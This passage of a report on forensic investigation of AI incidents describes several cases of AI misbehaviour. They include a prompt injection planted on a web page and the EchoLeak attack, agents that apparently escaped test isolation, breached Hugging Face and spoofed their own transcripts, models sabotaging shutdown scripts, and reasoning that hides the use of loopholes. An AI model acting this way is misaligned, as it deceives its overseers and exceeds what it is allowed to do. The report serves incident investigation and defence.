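The insurer can do most of this with grey-box access. It can match logs with documents, reconstruct how an instruction reached the model, replay the context and measure changes over time. It can't look for a cause inside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several methods for doing that, all of which require white-box access.

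One method traces an output to training data by estimating how the model would have changed if a particular example had counted for more. In its classic form, the influence of a training example *z* on an output *y* is

*I*(*z*, *y*) = −∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Each gradient ∇*L* describes how small changes to the model's weights would alter that loss, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A negative value means that giving *z* more weight during training would make the output more likely. Nobody can calculate *H* exactly for a large model, so investigators use approximations, and different approximations may identify different examples.

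To compare weights, an investigator needs an earlier copy of the model that they trust. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's shows whether the model changed and which parts changed most, but not what the changes do. Legitimate fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can also alter many weights slightly. Replaying the customer's context on both copies is more useful. If the false condition appears only on the newer copy, the cause lies in the training between them.

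Other white-box methods examine the model's intermediate calculations for unusual patterns, look for backdoors, or use membership inference to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the results of all these methods as indicators. Finding the false condition in the training data would not prove that the model learned it there, because the model can also invent such conditions.

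With black-box access, an investigator can only question the system and study its answers. To test whether a financial assistant favours one product, for example, the investigator could send many pairs of client descriptions that differ in a single detail and count how often the assistant recommends that product. The investigator could also train a surrogate, a model that imitates the system's answers, and examine that. However, the surrogate may produce the same output as the original for different reasons, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still lacks good ways to measure how uncertain such findings are.

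Their hypothetical case of the assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product shows how access affects the conclusions. The assistant eventually also triggers an unauthorised transaction, although policy checks are supposed to control its transaction tool. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White box | Training-data attribution links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
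| Advisory firm | Grey box | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black box | The harmful pattern is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The grades are a sensible general guide, but confidence depends on the claim as well as the access. The firm can be quite sure that its policy checks ran as configured, because its logs record them. The provider's "high" grade is generous if it is based only on influence estimates, given the warnings about those methods. Training a copy without the suspect examples and showing that the steering disappears would justify the grade much better.

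The poisoned examples may explain why the assistant attempted the unauthorised transaction, but the firm also has to explain why its controls allowed it. If the policy checks ran as configured and the transaction still went through, the configuration was probably inadequate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list weak tool authorisation among the possible causes at the start, and finding the poisoned data doesn't rule it out.

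### Analysing incidents involving agents

Agents complicate causal analysis because they take many steps and can change the outside world between them. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework based on methods for studying human error in aviation and other safety-critical work. Those methods trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from an individual's mistake to the organisation's practices. The framework for agents divides the chain into three kinds of factor:

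- System factors are built in before the task begins. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page with a planted instruction.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for analysis, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

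One example is an agent that adds payments to a website. Overlooking existing payment code and writing a duplicate would be an observation error. Failing to recognise that a subscription requires repeated billing would be an error of understanding. Building its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available would be a poor decision, and leaving out error handling would be a mistake in carrying out the plan.

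Each kind of factor requires different records. System prompts and change logs help investigators test system factors, while user requests, retrieved text and tool details help them test contextual factors. Reasoning text, responses and actions are relevant to all three kinds. Investigators can therefore use the framework to see which explanations they lack the evidence to test.

Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The email with hidden instructions was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to block the instructions or the outgoing data was a system factor. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Choosing between these explanations would require detailed activity logs and reasoning text that Microsoft has not published.

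The framework is good for generating hypotheses, but it doesn't test them. "Failed to understand the source of an instruction" could describe almost any successful prompt injection, so on its own it explains little. The categories are more useful for finding repairs. The insurer could block the page, change how its scaffolding handles retrieved text, or ask the provider for a model that follows fewer instructions from documents. Any of these might have prevented the answer about the plumber.

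### Automated fault-finding

Reading an agent's log can take a person hours, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, an automated investigator has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

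The definition of a decisive error resembles a replay. A step in a failed run contains a decisive error if the run would succeed once that step's action was replaced with a correct one and the rest of the run followed from it. When several steps qualify, the benchmark counts only the earliest.

Three experts studied the logs to choose the answers. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial annotations. They discussed the difficult cases until they agreed, but their agreement does not prove that correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed. A tool's score therefore measures how closely the tool's answers match the experts' judgement.

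Zhang and colleagues tested three approaches, in which a model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain one. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible, but only 14.2% for finding the exact step.

Results improved considerably in 2026. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had one model map which steps in the log used earlier results, and a second model follow the map backwards and check it against the log. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also traced how errors spread, and looked separately for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, combined a map of dependencies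 with one of how each suspected error affected later steps.

| Work | Logs tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | Systems designed by an algorithm | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | A system designed by people | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Systems designed by an algorithm | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | A system designed by people | 74.1% | 32.8% |
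| Deng and colleagues | All 184 logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Deng and colleagues have the best step accuracy of the three when the two sets are combined, ahead of Bakish and colleagues at about 47% and Liao and colleagues at about 45%. The ranking is still unsettled, however. The teams used different underlying models, so the gap may not come entirely from the method. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, used the internal calculations of a model reading the log, and report beating the strongest method they compared against by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two sets.

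In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent used it to compare two rankings, and the system reported that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent had left it out of the comparison. The method correctly identified that step as the cause, although the wrong total appeared only later.

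Better models account for some of the progress. Bakish and colleagues found the correct step in 46.4% of the algorithm-designed cases by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the raw log. With the older Sonnet 4, they found it in 20.6% of cases from the raw log and 48.4% after grouping consecutive steps by the same agent. An investigator with an older model may therefore get much better results by grouping the steps this way.

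Naming the correct agent is easier than finding the correct step, but less informative. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the correct agent in 59.8% of the logs from the human-designed system but found the correct step in 6.9%. Those logs involved fewer than six agents on average, so a tool could often name the right one for the wrong reason.

Tools often come close to the correct step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of its software-engineering cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. A short list of steps can save an investigator hours of reading even when the tool's first choice is wrong.

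Simple rules can also score close to a model judge. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares a GPT-4o judge with a rule that always attributes the failure to the last step. On the 58 logs from the human-designed system, the judge was right on 10 (17.2%) and the rule on 7 (12.1%).

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a more serious problem in three later benchmarks. One of them, Who&When Pro, creates failures by inserting errors. In one of its systems, the agent's reasoning text stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time without using the reasoning's content. Models trained on these logs scored almost perfectly, but when the researchers added reasoning after the error, their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared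 with at most nine for models without this training.

This makes high scores on inserted errors hard to apply to real incidents. Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3% on a selection from Who&When Pro, well above its score on the original benchmark. The method uses general-purpose models without special training, so it may not have exploited the same clue, but inserted errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a simple word-based classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

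The insurer should also be careful about using such a tool to investigate an attack. Who&When contains failed attempts to answer difficult questions, so it doesn't measure whether a tool can distinguish an attack from a benign failure. Methods built for it assume that the run failed and look for the step responsible. If a planted sentence caused the answer about the plumber, the tool might correctly identify the step at which the chatbot followed it but not show how the sentence got there.

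A model used to analyze the log may also follow an instruction planted in it, mistaking it for evidence. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI systems used for forensic analysis and suggests running these systems in isolated environments. The investigator should also check every cause the tool identifies against the original log and test the important ones by replay. Liao and colleagues' method uses a model to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but it does not rerun the task to check.

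### When several causes remain

Even a careful investigation may end with several causes. Suppose the insurer can still use both the old and new versions of its model, and tests each with and without the planted sentence. These figures are invented:

| Model | With the sentence | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| New version | 30 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The false condition became common only when the new model was used with the sentence. Removing the sentence would prevent about 97% of such outputs, and so would returning to the old model. The two fixes would prevent mostly the same outputs, so the investigator can't add the percentages or assign half the responsibility to each change. Testing only one of the changes would have led to a correct but incomplete explanation.

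The opposite problem arises when either of two causes is enough to produce the output. If the sentence is on two pages, removing only one may leave the rate at 30%, so each page looks harmless when tested separately. The investigator has to remove both to see that they mattered. Ten suspect components have 1,024 combinations, so the investigator has to use the logs to choose the plausible ones.

Who&When accepts only the earliest decisive error in such cases, which makes tools easier to score. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines several annotators' perspectives and scores the reasons a model gives for each step that contributed to the failure. This approach is closer to what an investigator needs, although the benchmark uses another language model to grade the reasons.

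Sometimes no experiment can separate the remaining causes. OpenAI thought that several training changes had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but its customers could not train versions with each change removed. An investigator in that position should name the combination and say which parts remain untested.

A written finding should give the comparison, the version tested and the explanations that are still open. For the insurer, it might read:

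In 100 replays of the recorded context on the current model, the false condition appeared 30 times. With one sentence removed from the help page, it appeared once in 100 replays. That sentence is therefore a major cause of the output on the current model. The model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text also contributed. The provider has not confirmed that the same version answered the customer, so this finding is only probable for the original answer. The tests do not show who wrote the sentence.

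## Establishing who or what was responsible

The insurer used replays to trace the false repair condition to one sentence on a help page, but the edit history shows only which account saved it. Suppose the account belongs to a colleague who says she copied a paragraph from the plumbing firm's website. The firm may have hidden the instruction there for any chatbot that read the page, or a marketing contractor may have added it without telling the firm. The colleague may have known about it, or somebody may have stolen her password. The sentence would affect the model in the same way in every case, so further replays can't establish who was responsible.

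The person who reports a harmful output may also have caused it. If the customer had spent an hour prompting the chatbot until it named the firm, the screenshot would be weak evidence of what other customers receive. OpenAI made a similar argument when The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. The insurer may share responsibility with the provider if the false condition first appeared after a model update that the insurer failed to test. An agent with tools may also do something that nobody asked for.

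More than one of these attributions can be correct. Attributing an incident to the model alone is incomplete, because people trained the model, gave it tools and decided how closely to watch it.

### Whether the AI system did it, and why

In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) ask two questions: whether an AI system caused an event and, if it did, what triggered its action. They concentrate on systems built or altered to do harm. An earlier version of the paper (2020) gives the example of an attacker who buys a delivery drone, alters it to drop its parcel on a particular person, and then restores the original software. An investigator who later seizes the drone finds nothing wrong with it. A clean system is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless records show that it was in the same state during the incident.

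The researchers tested how well a comparison with normal behaviour reveals such tampering. They trained 30 image classifiers of each of three kinds: untouched classifiers, classifiers for which the attacker had replaced the training images that should trigger the drop, and classifiers for which the attacker had kept those images and added others. All three kinds misclassified 44% of images overall. On the images that should trigger the drop, the error rate was 40% for the untouched classifiers, 99% after replacement and 42% after addition, so the comparison revealed only the cruder attack, replacement.

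The investigator had to find the careful attacker by trying images connected with the incident and seeing which ones wrongly triggered the drop. The insurer would similarly ask about burst pipes instead of running a general test. However, the drone case was fictitious, and the researchers left out ordinary engineering failures, which responders most often have to distinguish from an attack.

They also suggest asking how likely the suspect system is to have made the observed decisions, compared with other systems. Suppose the insurer can't find the customer's conversation in its logs and wonders whether the screenshot came from a fraudulent copy of its website. It runs the customer's question 200 times on its own chatbot and gets the disputed wording 20 times. A general-purpose chatbot that a fraudster might use produces it once in 200 runs. The wording is 20 times as likely to come from the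 insurer's system, so if the two explanations were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that its own chatbot wrote the answer is now about 95%. This doesn't rule out a forger who copied the wording from a genuine answer.

Gruber and Hilgert propose tracing each important action by an agent back through the transcript to its origin. The investigator then records whether the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence is inconclusive. When OpenClaw hands part of a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript can label the request as a user's message even though another agent wrote it. The transcript can also contain reasoning and tool results that never appeared on the user's screen, so a warning in the file doesn't prove that the user saw it.

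### Grok's claims about South Africa

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI said in a statement on X that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the Grok response bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broke internal policy and bypassed the usual review of prompt changes.

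xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. The explanation fits the symptoms well. An instruction added to every context would make the same subject appear in unrelated conversations, and removing it would stop the behaviour quickly.

The published prompts showed outsiders what xAI said Grok's instructions were after the incident, but the company did not release the altered text, the edit history, the approval records or the name of the person responsible. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the change was unauthorised, whether a manager had asked for it, or whether the prompts on GitHub were the ones in use. They could confirm when the strange replies appeared, which supports the stated timing of the change but not the account of who approved it.

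Grok's replies to some users had included the claim that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. The claim matched the later statement in that there had been an instruction, but it was poor evidence of who gave it. A model can produce a made-up explanation, and it can treat any text in the system prompt as an instruction from its creators, whoever wrote it.

The decisive records for establishing an employee's responsibility link a person to the edit and show what that person had permission to do. xAI may have had these records, and an independent reviewer could have examined them without publishing the employee's name.

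### Linking the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder turned out to be a large group of OpenAI agents that OpenAI had been testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they communicated by leaving messages in Artifactory, an internal service they could install software packages from.

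OpenAI's technical report gives these dates for what its staff and systems detected:

| Date in 2026 | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a file | OpenAI reports no detection at the time |
| About May 26 | Agents use the messages to help them reach the internet | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
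| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigate an outage of Artifactory | They find that somebody has gained administrator-level control, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume | Leaders of incident response don't yet grasp the importance of the messages |
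| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI has linked them to it |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| July 19 | An alert leads to another ExploitGym run | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

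OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The table also shows that "OpenAI knew" is too broad a finding, because a team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff knew of it in June, but the leaders who might have stopped the tests in early July did not understand what it meant. An investigator needs to establish who received each warning, what it contained and what that person could do about it.

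Three matching pieces of evidence linked the two companies. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already detected the theft of two of those credentials and replaced them. Its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account.

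Any one match could have had another explanation. For example, two attackers can obtain the same credential. Together, the matches were much stronger evidence because the companies had gathered their evidence separately. They still did not rule out a human intruder who had taken over OpenAI's systems and was working from inside them. To rule that out, investigators needed records showing that the agents themselves took the actions.

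### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI gave such records to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two organisations carried out a single investigation, so the copy of the report on Redwood's website is not a second, independent confirmation. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own technical account.

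The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning text, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To check that the transcripts matched the board, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is good evidence that agents wrote the messages, and other investigators could use the same method. But the sample is small for so high a figure. If the reviewers had traced 99 of the 100 messages, the true share could still have been as low as about 95%.

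Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. The timestamps for individual actions were reconstructed, and the reviewers checked them against 20 exact times from OpenAI. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The reviewers thought agents were unlikely to have materially altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

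Some of the transcripts were partly false because the agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear examples. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but successful concealment would be harder to find. When agents can alter their own records, an investigator should compare the transcripts with logs that the agents can't reach, such as the victim's.

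The reviewers also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers could not read them by hand in six days. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies, but doubted they would have caught any. A different company's model would have been a better choice, or at least a useful second opinion.

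OpenAI set the review period and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely match questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers, but they stand by their findings.

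The reviewers' limits matter most for judging OpenAI's share of responsibility. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had investigated. They also couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

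OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. It also took nine days, from June 26 to July 5, to recognise the earlier takeover of Artifactory. Anthropic's case took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches before that date.

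### Counting participants and inferring motive

The reviewers' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it was bound to make participation look common. When they asked for fuller data, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the main message board's address. The claim that roughly 1,200 agents used the board is based on the 1,196 transcripts this search found.

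Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. This figure is less firm because it depends on whether an agent that helped for a few minutes, or only passed on a file, counts as taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. All these agents were separate runs of two models. Copies of one model share the same training and are likely to respond to an invitation in similar ways, so investigators should not count them like 700 independent human suspects.

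"Motive" here means the goal that best explains the agents' actions and reasoning text. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

The METR and Redwood reviewers, who had access to the reasoning text, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the secret string, or flag, that proved success, so more answers would have been of little use. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and their reasoning text shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in any other way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so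 an investigator who inferred the motive from how the scorer really worked would have missed it.

The reviewers also found that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway, which contradicts the suggestion that they didn't realise they were doing anything wrong. The dispute about what they were looking for is less settled. OpenAI's technical report says that agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and that one downloaded a private archive of test material. With hundreds of agents involved, some may have been looking for answers while most were looking for information about the scorer.

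The evidence fits well with the agents having acted beyond their instructions, since the tasks told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability. But agents also received requests from other agents, and an OpenAI researcher told the reviewers that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI says it trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and that the unintended message board and internet access existed during this training. The model may plausibly have learned some of the behaviour during that training, but this remains a hypothesis because nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without the message board and internet access.

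OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion to the company's own models, which were running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The agents chose the target, but people at OpenAI decided how to train them, which protections to switch off and when to resume the tests. Investigators who named only the agents would leave out the decisions that OpenAI can change.

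### Reasoning text as evidence

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text may not be a reliable record of why the model acted, and a customer may not even have the original. Gruber and Hilgert note that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only a summary. An insurer might therefore have to judge why an agent acted from a model-written summary of its reasoning.

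The full text of a model's reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

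Given these figures, the absence of any mention of an influence in the reasoning text is only weak evidence that there was none. If the insurer initially puts the chance that the planted sentence influenced the chatbot at 50%, and the model would mention such an influence 25% of the time, then finding no mention lowers that chance only to about 43%.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) measured something different and found much lower rates. The researchers asked models paired questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be giving its real reasons in both. They found such rationalisation in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Because the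 same Claude model looks unreliable on one test and excellent on the other, an investigator can't quote a single "faithfulness rate" for a model.

METR's experiments of August 2025 help to explain the gap. Models could use a simple hint without writing anything down, but when a hint took several steps to use, those steps nearly always appeared in the reasoning. In a larger set of tests that OpenAI published in December 2025, monitors detected misbehaviour better from reasoning text than from actions and answers alone, and longer reasoning generally helped. An elaborate plan is therefore more likely to leave a trace in the reasoning than a small bias, such as one towards a particular plumbing firm.

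In transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and a looser definition gave estimates of around 50%. They wrote this openly in their reasoning, apparently without expecting the scorer to read it. Such statements deserve more weight than innocent ones, because an agent that writes only good intentions may still have a harmful goal it didn't write down. A stated plan to fake a result is stronger evidence if the logs show the agent carrying it out.

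### Changing the instruction to test intent

A claim about a model's intent can be tested if it predicts what the model will do under different instructions, as in a 2025 dispute over models that resisted being shut down.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could avoid this by altering the shutdown script. In the first published results, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Some commentators took this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

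Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. If self-preservation had driven the behaviour, clarifying which instruction took priority should not have removed it so easily.

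Palisade then tested more models and more wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly instructed not to, up to 97% of the time in one setup. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated the instruction and on whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

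Ambiguity therefore explains the behaviour of some models well and others poorly. A model that keeps resisting under a clear instruction has disobeyed, but it may have done so because it learned in training to finish tasks almost no matter what, rather than because it wanted to survive. An investigator could test this by removing the unfinished problems. A model that resists only to finish its work should then stop resisting, while one that resists to keep running should continue.

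The insurer can use the same method on an agent that pays a £500 refund. Suppose the system prompt contains the instructions "resolve complaints at first contact" and "avoid refunds above £200". The investigator replays the recorded context 100 times with the payment tool disconnected, and the agent tries to refund more than £200 in 30 runs. The investigator then changes the second instruction to "never refund more than £200, even if the complaint stays open" and repeats the test. If the attempts fall to zero, the main responsibility lies with whoever wrote the vague instruction, although the true rate could still be up to about 3% after 100 clean runs. If the agent still makes the attempt in 28 runs, the wording was not the problem, and the insurer has reason to examine the model or look for another instruction in the context.

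In the Hugging Face case, the METR and Redwood reviewers could read what the agents wrote about the scorer, but they couldn't test on the main model whether a clearer ban on outside systems would have stopped the attack.

### Evidence for and against each attribution

The investigator should look for the evidence in the right-hand column before naming anyone.

| Attribution | What would support it | What would defeat it |
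|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Records from separate organisations that tie the planted text or login to the same outsider | Proof that an authorised person wrote the text, or that the outsider's account was itself stolen |
| User who provoked the output | A full conversation in which the user steers the model, and replays in which the output disappears without those messages | The same output from neutral questions, or signs that somebody else used the account |
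| Employee | An edit history, approval records and device logs that place one person at the change | A stolen login, or a manager's approval, which moves responsibility to the organisation |
| Provider's update | The provider's release record, and the same shift at other customers or in saved test contexts | Examples from before the update, or a change of the customer's own that explains the shift |
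| Model acting beyond its instructions | Complete instructions and tool logs, with behaviour that persists when the limits are clear | A planted instruction, a person operating the tools, or an ambiguity whose removal stops the behaviour |

Knowing who benefits from an output gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove who was responsible. The answer about burst pipes sent customers to the plumbing firm, which gives the firm a motive, but a competitor hoping to discredit it could have planted the same sentence.

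Suppose an independent web archive captured the firm's page a week before the colleague edited the insurer's help page, and the capture contains the hidden sentence. The insurer can then conclude that the sentence came from the firm's website and that the colleague probably didn't write it. It still can't tell whether the owner, a contractor or an intruder added the sentence to the firm's page. The records that could show this belong to the firm and its web host.

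## Reporting findings to regulators and courts

The insurer can now show that a planted sentence probably caused the false answer and that the sentence came from the plumbing firm's website, but not who wrote it. Its report has to address cause, source and authorship separately. Otherwise, a regulator may misjudge the cause, or the insurer may accuse the firm of something nobody has proved.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say a forensic report must have methods and a chain of custody that withstand challenge, be understandable to a non-specialist, convey uncertainty faithfully, and meet any legal deadline. Deadlines often conflict with the other requirements, because a regulator may want a report within days and an investigation can take weeks.

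### Writing a finding

A sound finding separates what somebody recorded (the observation), what the tests suggest about the cause (the inference) and who was responsible (the attribution). A reader should be able to reject the attribution without doubting the observation.

An investigator who calls an answer "abnormal" should state what it was compared with. The investigator can write that the answer broke a rule, was rare in earlier samples, or appeared only after a version change. If nobody took earlier samples, the investigator should say so.

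Suppose the insurer's first draft reads: "The plumbing firm hacked our chatbot and caused it to give an abnormal answer. We have removed the malicious content, and the problem cannot happen again." A defensible version, with invented figures, might be:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observation | On March 3, the chatbot told a customer that cover depended on using a named plumber. Our log holds the full context and the raw output. The policy has no such condition, so the answer broke version 4 of our output rules. |
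| Comparison | None of 40 answers to burst-pipe questions before launch contained the condition. A sample of that size leaves room for a true rate of up to about 7%. |
| Inference | On March 12, we replayed the recorded context on the provider's current model version. The condition appeared in 30 of 100 replays, and in 1 of 100 after we removed one sentence from a help page. The sentence is very probably a major cause on this version, and probably caused the original answer. |
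| Attribution | An archived copy of the firm's website contains the same sentence. We have not established who wrote it, or whether the firm or our employee knew about it. |
| Rival explanations | The model sometimes invents the condition without the sentence. An update by the provider may also have made it more likely to follow such text. |
| Missing access | The provider has not confirmed which version answered the customer. We cannot examine the model's internals. |
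| Repair | We removed the sentence on March 14. The condition has not appeared in 1,500 test answers since, which suggests a rate below 0.2% for questions like those we tested. |

The second version is longer, but the insurer won't have to withdraw it if the firm proves that an intruder altered its website. It also gives the provider specific claims to confirm or dispute.

Investigators should rate their confidence in each claim separately. In the hypothetical financial assistant case, saved transcripts can make it almost certain that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product, even if nobody can tell whether the updated model would do the same.

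There is no agreed vocabulary for expressing degrees of confidence. A report that uses "probably" should define it, for instance as a better-than-even chance, and give the underlying counts so that readers can judge the finding themselves.

How a company categorises an event can also determine who responds and whether a law or contract obliges the company to report it, according to *Responding to AI Incidents*, by Bruder and Lilley of the law firm Mayer Brown and Driscoll of FTI Consulting. Staff should therefore describe what happened in plain terms and let a lawyer decide whether it meets a statutory definition.

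### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act places the most detailed duties on investigators, but those duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as credit scoring, emergency triage, and pricing life or health insurance. A chatbot that answers questions about home insurance would not normally qualify. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models, so neither would apply to an insurer that rents one.

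| Law | Trigger | What the company must do, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 12 | A provider builds a high-risk system | Make it record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| EU, Article 19 | The provider controls the system's logs | Keep them for at least six months, subject to other law |
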